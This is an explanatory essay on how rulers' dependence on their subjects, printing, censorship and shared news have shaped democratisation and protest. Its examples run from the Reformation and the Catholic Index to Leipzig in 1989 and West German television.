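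Suppose the elite can afford to pay each poor family 10 a year, and a revolution would be worth 6 a year to the family after subtracting the damage it causes. Suppose also that the elite pays only when the poor can threaten revolution. If they can do so in only one year out of ten, they can expect payments to average about 1 a year, so they do better to revolt while they can. If they can do so in eight years out of ten, payments will average about 8 a year, and the poor will accept them rather than revolt. The vote is worth 10 a year to each poor family, because poor voters can set the taxes themselves. When the threat is rare, the elite can therefore prevent a revolution only by giving up control of the government.

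Constant pressure can therefore make democracy less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state long before it became a full democracy. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, said in 1831 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

Acemoglu and Robinson also considered whether the Enlightenment had changed the elite's values, which is close to Howard's account of how ordinary people gained the vote. Enlightenment ideas were well known across Europe by the early nineteenth century, so they don't explain why Germany and Sweden democratised so much later than Britain and France. Changing values seem to have mattered more for women's suffrage. The timing is weaker evidence against the possibility that Enlightenment ideas persuaded poor people to demand the vote.

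England's Swing riots allow a more direct test. Farm labourers rioted in 1830 and 1831, between two general elections, the second of which was effectively a referendum on reform. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Places with more riots nearby swung further towards candidates who supported reform. By even the smallest of their main estimates, the riots accounted for about half of the reformers' gains. The number of riots nearby did not predict the results of the earlier election, which suggests that these places weren't already more favourable to reform.

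The Great Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3% of England's population to 4–6%, but the farm labourers who had rioted still couldn't vote. The riots seem to have influenced voters more than members of Parliament. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) finds that peaceful campaigning and political self-interest helped the reform bill pass the Commons by 302 to 301 in March 1831, and that urban violence had some influence but rural violence did not.

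*Workers of the World, Unite!* tests the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938, measuring the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. The results strongly support the theory, although a revolution in a neighbouring country can inspire reformers as well as frighten elites. There is also some evidence that war led to wider voting rights, as we might expect if governments needed willing soldiers.

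### Strikes and soldiers who refuse to shoot

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About half of the mainly non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

They explain the difference largely by the number of people who take part. More people will stay home from work or join a march than will take up arms, and a large movement is likely to include people the regime needs, as well as relatives of its soldiers. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the Shah's export revenue, so even a ruler who hardly needed taxpayers depended on workers. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the army turned against President Ferdinand Marcos, and troops sent to crush the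 mutiny refused to drive through the crowds protecting the mutineers.

A ruler can easily replace a few people who refuse orders. In May 1989, Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced him, and in early June soldiers cleared the protesters from the city, killing at least several hundred people.

The comparison may overstate the advantage of non-violence, because people are more likely to take up arms when peaceful protest looks hopeless. Non-violent revolutions also succeed less often than they used to. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65% succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% did after 2010. About 8% of violent revolutions succeeded in that later period.

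Governments have become better at dividing and outlasting protest movements, and Chenoweth adds that the movements have become smaller. Campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7% of the population at their peak, compared with 1.3% after 2010. Recent campaigns have also relied more on street demonstrations than on strikes. A government can often wait for a demonstration to end, but a general strike costs it money every day.

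### When rulers need people less

Kuwait's rulers once depended on pearl merchants for revenue. Around 1910, several leading merchants left for Bahrain in protest at new taxes, and the ruler gave way to get them back. After oil exports began in 1946, the ruling family no longer needed the merchants' money. The merchants largely withdrew from politics in return for a share of the oil wealth, as Jill Crystal recounts in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990).

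The merchants did well out of this arrangement, but they could no longer insist on it. When a ruler depends less on his subjects, the bargaining theory gives more reason to expect them to lose control over him than to lose income. He may stay generous because he is kind or can easily afford it, but he can stop when he likes. Kuwait did elect a parliament in 1963, soon after independence, when Iraq was claiming the country and the ruler had reason to want public support. Emirs have since suspended it three times, most recently in 2024.

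People may keep rights they won partly because rulers depended on them, even after that dependence ends. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Acemoglu and Robinson's model can't show how long rights would last, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. In the model, an elite that faces no threat of revolution keeps power and pays nothing to people who don't yet have the vote.

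In the past, rulers who stopped needing the public usually came to need someone else. Bahrain's monarchy suppressed mass protests in 2011 with police recruited partly from abroad and the backing of Saudi troops. Foreign forces have fewer ties to the public, but they can have demands of their own. Egypt's sultans relied on an army of enslaved soldiers, the mamluks, who had no local families to be loyal to. In 1250, the mamluks killed the sultan and took power.

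## Printing and the authority of church and state

Rulers depend on what people believe as well as on what they supply, and the French philosopher Condorcet thought that printing had put belief beyond rulers' control. In his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795), he argued that a despot could take over every school and still fail to control what people learned, because they could read books alone and in silence. He thought there were too many books, and too many copies of each, for anyone to shut out the truth completely, and that a press in one free part of the world would be enough to keep spreading it.

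Condorcet wrote this while hiding from France's revolutionary government, which had ordered his arrest after he printed an attack on its new constitution. He died in a cell in March 1794. A year later, after Robespierre's fall, the legislature paid for 3,000 copies of the *Sketch*. The book outlasted the people who hunted him, as his theory predicts, but the press hadn't protected him from them.

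The evidence that rulers struggle to suppress printed ideas is much better than the evidence that printing brings truth or freedom.

### What printing changed

Printers could make many copies of a text more cheaply than scribes because they did much of the work only once. Dittmar and Seabold (2017), in *New Media and Market Structure*, an early draft of their study, give an example from 1483. Setting the type for 20 pages of Plato cost an Italian press 3 florins, and a good scribe charged about 1 florin to copy 20 pages. Leaving aside paper and the work of running the press, the two costs were about equal at three copies, and this press printed almost 1,000.

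Prices then kept falling, by 2.4% a year for over a century, according to Dittmar and Seabold's article for LSE. At that rate, a book that cost 100 would cost about 9 after 100 years (0.976¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09). Part of the fall came from a change in the kinds of books people bought. For books of similar content and quality, prices fell by 1.7% a year, which would bring the same book down to about 18.

The number of producers grew too. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press (Rubin 2011, *Printing and Protestants*). Guild rules mostly didn't cover printing, so outsiders could enter the trade if they had the money. In the mid-1500s, a full set of equipment cost four to ten years of a skilled worker's wages. *What is an Incunabulum?* (Fourie) puts output at about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years of printing and almost 200 million in the next hundred.

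Large print runs also made books hard to destroy. Suppose censors find and burn 99% of the copies of any book they dislike, and that each copy has the same chance of escaping. The chance that at least one survives is:

Ten handwritten copies: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

1,000 printed copies: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

Real censors can do better than this, because they can seize a whole print run before it leaves the shop. In 1553 Michael Servetus had about 1,000 copies of a book against the doctrine of the Trinity secretly printed in France. Catholics and Protestants both hunted for them, and Geneva's authorities burned Servetus at the stake. Three copies survive, which is enough to preserve the text for historians but too few to spread its ideas to many people.

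### Whether presses made cities Protestant

Martin Luther began his public attack on the Catholic Church in 1517, and within three years his 30 publications had sold over 300,000 copies. Most people couldn't read, but a typical pamphlet had only about eight pages and could be read aloud in public. Peddlers also sold single sheets with pictures that mocked the pope. Books were expensive to transport, so printers usually reprinted texts locally. If print spread the Reformation, then cities with their own press should have been more likely to turn Protestant.

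In a simple comparison of cities across central and western Europe, Rubin found that those with a press by 1500 were less likely to become Protestant. But printers preferred large cities with bishops and universities, where Catholic influence was strong. The Church was also one of their biggest early customers, ordering prayer books, papal decrees and indulgences, the certificates of forgiveness that Luther objected to.

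Rubin first adjusted for city size, bishops, universities, trade links, political status and location. These adjustments can't account for unrecorded differences, such as literacy before printing arrived, so he also used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg built his press. The early printers were mainly Gutenberg's partners and apprentices, who kept the method of casting metal type secret, and printing spread outwards from Mainz as they moved. If distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only by making a press more or less likely, Rubin could use the differences in printing that came from distance to estimate how presses affected religion.

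| Year | Extra chance of being Protestant, adjusting for recorded differences | Extra chance, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52 points |
| 1560 | 9 points | 44 points |
| 1600 | 11 points | 29 points |

In the published version, Rubin (2014) puts the effect at a minimum of 29 points by 1600.

The gap between the two columns is uncomfortably large. Rubin attributes it to printers' preference for places where the Church was strong, which would hide most of the effect in the simpler comparison. That is plausible, but cities near Mainz may also have differed in some unrecorded way that made them receptive to Luther. Rubin found no sign that they were more likely to have a bishop or self-government, or that they were growing faster. Still, a different statistical method gave weaker results, with no detectable effect in 1600.

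The method also works only where neighbouring cities could adopt different religions, which mostly means the Holy Roman Empire, a patchwork of German and nearby territories. In Spain and England one religion prevailed throughout, so the method cannot be used there. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the book*, doubt that the German pattern holds elsewhere. Presses probably helped the Reformation in Germany, but the 52-point estimate is too precise to rely on.

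### Competition between printers

Competition between printers may have done more to spread the Reformation than the mere presence of a press. City councils at first opposed the reformers, and they were also valuable customers, so a city's only printer could lose the council's work by publishing Luther. Where several firms competed, usually only one had the council's contract, and the others needed something else that would sell. Printers didn't have to share Luther's beliefs to publish him. Johann Knappe of Erfurt published both Luther's works and the papal decree condemning him.

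Dittmar and Seabold tested this on 191 German-speaking cities. To sort thousands of religious publications into Protestant and Catholic, they used the titles, which were long at the time. They trained a program on the title wording of 459 authors whose religion they knew, and it classified 86% of those authors correctly. They counted each city's printing firms in the decade before Luther's protest, because the Reformation itself drew in new printers afterwards.

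Among cities in the same area, those with at least two printing firms went on to produce about 265 more Protestant publications by 1554 than cities with only one. There was no clear difference for Catholic publications.

Because a city with several printers may simply have had a livelier public, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers between 1508 and 1517 to estimate the effect of competition. Printers often agreed not to compete, and a death tended to break up these agreements and bring in new firms. The timing of a death is unlikely to depend on how much a city would later like Luther. Dittmar and Seabold estimate that each extra firm added about 134 Protestant publications and 56 Catholic ones, so competition increased religious argument on both sides, though apparently more for the Protestant challengers.

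The link between Protestant printing and Reformation laws is weaker. Dittmar and Seabold estimate that a city with 2.7 times as much early Protestant printing was 22 to 34 percentage points more likely to pass a Reformation law. When they compared cities only with others in the same area, the estimate fell to 17 points and was no longer clearly different from zero.

*Media, markets and institutional change* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2015), an earlier version of the work, reports that competition among publishers mattered most where city governments had the least legal independence from feudal lords. This is encouraging for people who think information can limit power without elections. But the benefit came from having several independent publishers who could profit from dissent, and a ruler can have a press in every town without having such publishers.

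### Who gained from the Reformation

The Reformation broke the Catholic Church's monopoly, but much of the Church's power went to princes and city councils. Rulers who turned Protestant could take over church land and appoint the clergy. Henry VIII made himself head of the English Church. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their subjects, who could emigrate if they disagreed. Davide Cantoni, Jeremiah Dittmar and Noam Yuchtman found in 2018 that construction in Protestant areas shifted from churches to secular buildings, especially rulers' palaces and administrative offices.

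Ordinary people tried to use print for themselves. In early 1525, rebellious peasants in southern Germany drew up the Twelve Articles, which demanded an end to serfdom and the right to choose their own pastors. Printers across Germany reissued the text within weeks. The princes sent armies, which killed tens of thousands of peasants, and Luther published a pamphlet urging the princes on. People in many regions had learned through print that they shared grievances, but print did not equip them to fight trained soldiers.

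More than a century of religious conflict followed, including the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, which killed several million people. Dynastic rivalry was also a major cause of these wars, so nobody can say how many of the deaths to attribute to the press. But if print was responsible for the success of the Reformation, it also helped create the religious division that people fought over.

### Why the Ottoman Empire printed so late

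Muslims in the Ottoman Empire didn't set up a press for books in Arabic script until 1727, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. Ignorance of printing can't explain the delay, since Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians followed in the 1560s. The Ottomans didn't reject all new technology either, as they were quick to adopt firearms.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, explain the difference by how rulers got people to pay taxes. A sultan's revenue was the size of the economy multiplied by the share of it he could collect. Religious scholars raised that share by telling people that his rule was legitimate, and people listened because the scholars controlled teaching, which was mainly oral. Cheap books would have weakened that control.

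Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy is worth 100 and the sultan collects 20% of it. Printing would raise its value to 110, but if it also weakened people's trust in the scholars so that he could collect only 15%, his revenue would fall from 20 to 16.5. He would do better to keep the press out, even though his subjects would be poorer. Guns raised no such conflict, since they helped him collect more.

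In Coşgel and colleagues' account, European kings had less to lose from printing than Ottoman sultans did, because the Church had already become a weaker source of legitimacy by the fourteenth century, when the French crown largely controlled the papacy. The sultans allowed printing in Arabic script only once powerful local families could give them another source of support.

The evidence that the Ottoman sultans banned printing is weak. Many books say that Sultan Bayezid II outlawed it on pain of death in the 1480s and that his son renewed the ban in 1515. Leber's *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* traces the story to André Thevet, a French writer who told it in 1584 without giving a source. Nobody has found either decree in the Ottoman archives. Thevet dates the first decree to 1483, the year Bayezid received a printed Italian geography book as a gift.

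A decree that does exist, issued by Sultan Murad III in 1588, ordered officials to protect two Italian merchants who were importing books printed in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Leber concludes that the authorities never prohibited printing and that imports could meet the small demand. Coşgel and colleagues themselves report that historians put Ottoman literacy at only 2–3% as late as the early nineteenth century. Arabic type was also difficult to make, although Italian printers had managed it in the sixteenth century. Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* lists this difficulty as one of several explanations.

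In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), the historian Kathryn Schwartz objects to asking what took the Ottomans so long to adopt print, because the question treats Europe's experience as the standard. Handwritten books served Ottoman readers well, and the people who made them didn't necessarily see print as a threat. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, shows that religious scholars edited and proofread for the new presses, and that calligraphers helped design the books. But her evidence comes from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so it can't show how scholars would have reacted in 1500.

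The permission of 1727 gives Coşgel and colleagues some support. It announced that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again, which sounds as if someone had been hiding it. The accompanying religious ruling also excluded books on Islamic law, theology and Quranic interpretation, the subjects on which scholars' authority depended. Some official restriction therefore seems likely, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Muslims in Persia and Mughal India, where the Ottoman sultan had no power, also printed hardly anything before the nineteenth century.

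### Licences and the Catholic Index

European rulers who disliked what printers published usually tried to control the trade instead of abolishing it. Francis I of France did ban all printing in January 1535, after Protestants put up posters against the Mass, but he suspended the ban within weeks. A more durable method was to limit the number of printers and make them responsible for one another. In 1557 the English crown gave the Stationers' Company, a London guild, a near-monopoly of printing and the power to search for illegal presses. In 1686 Louis XIV's government capped the number of printing shops in Paris at 36. Such limits reduced competition among printers, which, if Dittmar and Seabold are right, was the feature of printing that most helped dissenters.

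England's licensing system ended in 1695, when Parliament let the law lapse. The objections members gave were mostly practical, such as the Stationers' monopoly and the cost to the book trade.

The Catholic Church published its first Index of forbidden books for the whole Church in 1559 and kept an Index until 1966. Two recent studies suggest that it did a lot of damage, even though banned books survive in libraries today. One of them, *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021), matched lists of banned books to records of what printers produced, and found that printers issued fewer works by authors on the Index and that censorship slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities.

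In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023), Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix studied members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. When censorship began, the scholars the Church banned were better on average than those it left alone, judging by how much they had published. The gap later shrank, which suggests that talented people had moved to safer subjects. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that censorship reduced their measure of publications per scholar by about 30%. They attribute roughly half of the loss to books that readers couldn't get and half to scholars choosing work that the Church would accept.

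The split depends on a model of how scholars choose a subject, so it is less certain than the fact that banned authors were unusually productive. Still, it reveals a gap in Condorcet's argument, because he imagined censors chasing books that already existed. Censorship is more effective when it keeps an author from writing the book at all, since there is then nothing to print.

Governments also used print for their own purposes. From 1631 Cardinal Richelieu backed a weekly newspaper, the *Gazette*, which carried the French crown's version of events. Standard forms and printed laws made it easier to run a large kingdom from the centre. The monarchy survived for more than three centuries after the first press reached Paris in 1470, and it was strongest about halfway through that period. China is even harder to reconcile with Condorcet's view. People there were printing books by the ninth century,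 and emperors ruled for another thousand years. The state used printed books to spread the texts that candidates had to master for its official examinations.

### How the *Encyclopédie* survived its ban

The *Encyclopédie*, edited by Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert, began to appear in Paris in 1751. It covered subjects from theology to pin-making, and its articles and cross-references mocked religious dogma. The royal council banned the first two volumes in 1752. In 1759 the crown withdrew its permission to publish, and the pope put the work on the Index.

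Chrétien-Guillaume de Lamoignon de Malesherbes, the official in charge of the book trade, sympathised with the Encyclopédie. When he had to order a search for Diderot's papers in 1752, he warned Diderot and offered to hide them in his own house. After 1759 he let the work continue quietly. The publishers had taken large sums from subscribers, and a real ban would have handed the business to foreign printers. The last ten volumes of text came out together in 1765, with title pages that falsely gave Neuchâtel, in Switzerland, as the place of publication.

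Diderot's own publisher, André Le Breton, censored the Encyclopédie because he feared prosecution. He secretly cut passages from the final volumes after Diderot had approved the proofs. Diderot discovered the cuts in 1764, too late to restore them.

The historian Robert Darnton estimates that about 24,000 sets of the *Encyclopédie*, counting all editions, existed by 1789, most of them in cheaper formats that the government tolerated. The first edition cost several years of a labourer's wages, and even later editions sold mainly to officials, lawyers, priests and nobles. The case supports Condorcet's claim that a book can survive a ban, and his remark about one free corner of the earth fits the threat of foreign competition. But the *Encyclopédie* also depended on friends inside the government. If a hostile official had held Malesherbes's post, Diderot would probably have lost his manuscripts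 and might have gone back to prison, where he had spent more than three months in 1749.

### Witch-hunting manuals and Harari's argument

In 1485 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, put several women on trial for witchcraft in Innsbruck. The bishop's representatives stopped the trial, and the bishop, who thought Kramer was senile, told him to leave. Kramer then wrote the *Malleus Maleficarum*, or *Hammer of Witches*, a manual on how to identify, interrogate and execute witches. Printers issued about thirty editions over the next two centuries. By the time Europe's witch trials ended, courts had executed perhaps 50,000 people.

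Like Luther a generation later, Kramer used the press to bypass the churchmen who had rejected him and reach readers directly. Technology that helps people get around authority helps those who are wrong as well as those who are right.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses this case in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information that is mainly a warning about AI. Harari argues that information mostly connects people, and can do so just as well when it is false. He rejects what he calls the naive view of information, in which more information leads to truth, and truth to wisdom and power. Accurate accounts take effort to produce and are often complicated or unpleasant, while fiction can be easy to produce, simple and flattering. He concludes that fiction tends to win out over truth in an open market for information. He contrasts Kramer's success with Copernicus's 1543 book on the motion of the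 planets, whose first printing of about 400 copies didn't sell out.

Harari argues that the scientific revolution came from institutions that looked for their own mistakes. Scientific societies and journals rewarded people for proving others wrong, whereas the Church claimed that its scripture could not be wrong.

Some of the evidence on witch-hunting supports him. In *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe*, Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao (2024) studied when more than 500 cities began to hold witch trials. Cities were more likely to start after new editions of the *Malleus* appeared and after nearby cities had held trials. But the worst persecution came around 1600, more than a century after the first edition, so the book can't have caused it alone. In *Witch Trials*, Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ (2018) found that trials were most common where Catholics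 and Protestants competed for followers. If they are right, print may have contributed more by dividing the Church than by spreading Kramer's instructions.

The comparison with Copernicus is weaker than it looks, because a scientific book can be influential with few readers if they include the leading people in its field. The astronomer Owen Gingerich spent decades tracking down nearly 600 surviving copies of the first two editions of Copernicus's *De revolutionibus*, and notes in the margins show that leading astronomers across Europe had read the book closely.

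Critics can also reply that print made errors much easier to correct. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in 1979 that print for the first time let scholars in different cities examine identical texts and tables, report mistakes and see them corrected in the next edition. Adrian Johns answered in 1998 that early printed books were full of errors and piracy, and that readers learned to trust them only after printers and scholars had worked out rules of conduct. Johns's account is closer to Harari's view, as is Dittmar's finding that scientific activity grew after printing arrived, particularly in places that also had universities and political competition.

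The difficulty with Harari's remedy is that somebody has to decide which institutions may filter information. The officials who compiled the Index also believed they were protecting people from dangerous falsehoods. Open argument at least allowed opponents of witch trials to publish. In 1631 the Jesuit Friedrich Spee, who had heard the confessions of condemned women, anonymously published an attack on the use of torture through a Protestant press, without his order's permission.

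### From the press to the vote

Coşgel and colleagues cite estimates that between 10% and 30% of people in western Europe could read in the sixteenth century. Cheap books gave people a reason to learn, but reading spread slowly, and political rights came even later. Nearly four centuries after Gutenberg, the Reform Act of 1832 still left more than nine in ten English people without a vote.

Low literacy can't explain all of that delay. A Swedish church law of 1686 required everyone, including servants, to learn to read to study the catechism. By the end of the eighteenth century nearly all Swedes could read at least simple religious texts, but most men couldn't vote for parliament until a reform of 1909, and women had to wait another decade. Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763, but until 1918 it kept a voting system that gave the votes of the rich extra weight.

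Rulers in both countries taught their subjects to read because they expected literacy to make people pious and obedient. Agustina Paglayan (2021), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education*, found that state schooling also came before democracy in most of the world. State-run primary schools appeared almost a century earlier on average, and in about three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most children had access to one before the transition.

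## How access to news turns into protest

People may learn a great deal about a bad government and still do nothing. One reason is that protest is dangerous for the first few people and much safer for those who join later, since police can easily arrest ten marchers but not 70,000. Whether someone joins therefore depends on how many others they expect to come. News can change that expectation even when it reveals nothing new about the government.

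### Ten people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must join before that person will. A threshold reflects fear as well as anger. Two people who hate the government equally will have different thresholds if only one of them could lose a job for joining.

The example below is a version of Granovetter's with ten people instead of 100. In the first crowd, one person is willing to protest alone. The next two will join only if they see two others protesting, so the protest stops at one person. In the second crowd, one of those two is slightly braver and joins after seeing a single protester. The next person then sees two protesters and joins, and so on until all ten are protesting.

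| | Thresholds | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|
| First crowd | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Second crowd | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

More generally, if a share *r* of a crowd is protesting now, the share protesting at the next step is *F(r)*, the proportion of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. The protest stops growing when *F(r)* = *r*, which happens at 10% in the first crowd and 100% in the second.

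The average threshold is 4.6 in the first crowd and 4.5 in the second, so an opinion poll would show little difference between them. A lack of protest is therefore poor evidence that people are content, and a large protest doesn't reliably show that they have suddenly become angrier.

In the model, a bigger crowd always makes people more willing to join, but this isn't true of everyone. ECONtribute, a research centre at the universities of Bonn and Cologne, reports an experiment with German activists. Left-wing activists were 5.8 percentage points more likely to take part in a demonstration if they expected a large turnout on their own side, but right-wing activists were 6.1 points less likely. In Hong Kong, students who learned that more of their fellow students planned to join a pro-democracy march also became less likely to go. They may have felt that they weren't needed. The safety of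 a large crowd probably matters more to people when soldiers might shoot at them.

### Why it matters that everyone hears the same news

People can see how many others have joined a protest in their own square, but they have to guess how many have joined across the country. The game theorist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that these guesses depend on common knowledge, which means facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows the others know, and so on.

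Imagine ten people who would each protest only if the other nine came too. An organiser posts each of them a leaflet giving the time and place, and each leaflet has a 90% chance of arriving. All ten arrive. But each reader can see only one leaflet, so from that reader's point of view the chance that the other nine also arrived is:

0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

Each reader also knows that the others have the same doubt, which is another reason to stay at home. If the organiser had read the leaflet aloud to all ten together, they would have learned no more about the protest, but each would have known that the other nine had heard about it too.

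A banned book that people read alone can convince all of them that the government is bad, while each still believes that few others agree. This is a problem for Condorcet's faith in printing. A broadcast, a public ceremony or a march is better at showing people that others agree with them.

People who hide their opinions, which is called preference falsification, make the guessing harder because they mislead one another as well as the ruler. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989), each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of lying. As the visible opposition grows, the penalty for joining it falls, so a small event can set off a rapid change in what people say in public.

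Kuran's main evidence is that revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977, a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he left the country 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it could succeed. That December, his aides were still looking for a country to take him when his French visa ran out. Afterwards, people spoke openly about grievances they had hidden, which made the revolution look inevitable.

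The theory is hard to test because nobody can measure thresholds in advance, and a failed uprising fits it as well as a successful one. But it does explain how a regime can lose control in a few weeks without any matching change in living standards or private opinion.

Expectations can also decide the outcome when nobody is hiding anything. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) describes a game in which ten people can join a revolt that needs at least three to succeed. Success is worth 1 to everybody. Each person has a private cost of joining, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and joins only if their chance of tipping the result exceeds that cost. Lohmann found three outcomes in which everyone's expectations turn out to be correct. The last column follows from Lohmann's figures for how likely each person is to join.

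| What people expect | Chance that each person joins | Chance that the revolt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will join | 0% | 0% |
| Very few will join | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| A fair number will join | 28% | 57% |

The people, costs and benefits are the same in all three rows. Only the expectations differ, and public information can change them.

The game is less convincing for very large protests, because one person's chance of tipping the result is then close to zero. Lohmann accepts that huge turnouts challenge this kind of theory. The German sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp replied that protesters overestimate their own influence, citing 1990 surveys of East Germans. But by then the respondents knew their protests had worked, which may have changed what they remembered believing.

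### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

In June 1953 about 500,000 East Germans took part in a revolt, which the authorities put down by force. There were no more mass demonstrations for 36 years. In the summer of 1989, tens of thousands of people left for the West through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and some of those who stayed began to protest in Leipzig.

Protesters in Leipzig already knew when and where to gather, without an organiser having to announce it, because St Nicholas' Church held prayers for peace on Mondays. *September 25, 1989*, published by the Museum in der Runden Ecke in the former Leipzig offices of the Stasi, the secret police, describes the first large march. Police blocked the way to the market, so the crowd took another route and ended up on the ring road, where the surprised police let it pass.

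| Monday | People on the march |
|---|---|
| 25 September | About 5,000 |
| 2 October | Up to 20,000 |
| 9 October | At least 70,000 |
| 6 November | 300,000 to 500,000 |

(Lohmann gives the lower figure for November and the museum the higher one. Leipzig had a little over 500,000 inhabitants, so the lower figure is easier to believe.)

The march on 9 October was the most frightening. Three days earlier, the local newspaper had printed a commissioned letter in which a militia commander warned that his men were ready to use force. The Museum in der Runden Ecke reports that 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting that evening. According to *9 October in Leipzig*, they had no order from Berlin to intervene and withdrew when they saw the size of the crowd. Two East Germans secretly filmed the march from a church tower, and West German television showed the pictures the next day. The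 Communist Party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, on 18 October. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and East Germany ceased to exist less than a year later.

An earlier study, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann 1994), treats 42 Monday demonstrations held between 1989 and 1991 as a source of information about the East German regime. Each East German knew from experience how the state had treated one family or one workplace, and the turnout showed how many others had reached the same conclusion about the regime. In Lohmann's account, the presence of ordinary people was especially informative because committed dissidents would have protested anyway. People also learned more from an unexpectedly large crowd than from a large one they had predicted. The later demonstrations shrank as people had less left to learn from them.

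This fits the numbers well, but so does a simpler explanation. After the security forces withdrew on 9 October, even people who had learned nothing new about the regime could march against it with much less danger. Both effects probably helped. Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to keep Soviet troops in their barracks also mattered a great deal, since Soviet troops had crushed the revolt of 1953. In Beijing that June, soldiers had put down a protest movement that was also very large and public.

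### What West German television did

By the 1980s, between 85% and 90% of East Germans regularly watched West German television, which was in their own language and often covered East German politics. They had this uncensored news for years before the mass protests of 1989, so news alone was not enough to bring people onto the streets.

Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that West German television made young East Germans more content with the regime. They used surveys that an East German research institute conducted between November 1988 and February 1989. The 3,564 respondents, whose average age was 23, used a four-point scale to say whether they believed in Marxism-Leninism, felt attached to East Germany and thought that those in power acted in line with their views. They put their unmarked questionnaires into a sealed urn.

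People who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch West German television, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would mislead. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used geographic differences in reception. The Dresden district was too far from the transmitters, and hills blocked much of the signal. About 32% of respondents there watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 98% in seven other districts. Dresden was otherwise similar to those districts in its economy, housing and votes in 1946, before television arrived. East Germans also moved so rarely that few could have left Dresden for better reception.

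To see how the method works, imagine that respondents in the other districts rated the regime 0.1 points higher on average. If television is the only reason for that gap, it must come from the extra 66% of people who watched, so the effect on each of them is:

0.1 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.15 points

Kern and Hainmueller's estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.26 points. On average, West German television raised support for the regime by 11% to 15%.

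Entertainment seems to be the main reason. Viewers of Western television were considerably more satisfied with how they could spend their free time, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Many East Germans had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs nearby, and Western programmes made the rest of life more bearable. There was weaker evidence that seeing unemployment and crime in the West made it less appealing to them.

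People's behaviour supports the survey results. In the Dresden district, counties with no reception had about 6 applications to emigrate per 1,000 residents, compared with fewer than 3 in counties with at least partial reception. Residents of the town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, and local officials begged the authorities to leave it alone because people had become more content and withdrawn all their applications to leave. In August 1988 the party leadership lifted nearly all restrictions on private dishes.

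The comparison has a weakness that better data from the same survey couldn't fix. People in Dresden knew that most other East Germans could watch Western television, and may have resented missing out. If so, the results reflect that resentment, and East Germans might have been no less loyal if none of them had been able to watch. The survey also covered only young people and ended before the crisis began.

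Viewers may have used Western news differently once there was a crisis to follow. *Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula, 2019) analyses 17,551 ratings that East Germans gave their own state media in weekly surveys in 1989. People who could check the state news against West German television strongly disapproved when it left out or falsified major events. The same channels that had kept viewers happy could therefore also expose their government's lies. But people who disapprove of a news programme won't necessarily risk marching past armed police.

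Holger Kern later concluded that West German television did not lead East Germans to protest, in an article discussed in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Kern repeated the test with 2,734 protests recorded between September 1989 and March 1990, many of them in police and Stasi files, as they explain in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They estimated the television signal in each county and adjusted for more than 20 differences between counties. Access to West German television had no detectable effect on whether a county had protests, either before or after the Wall opened.

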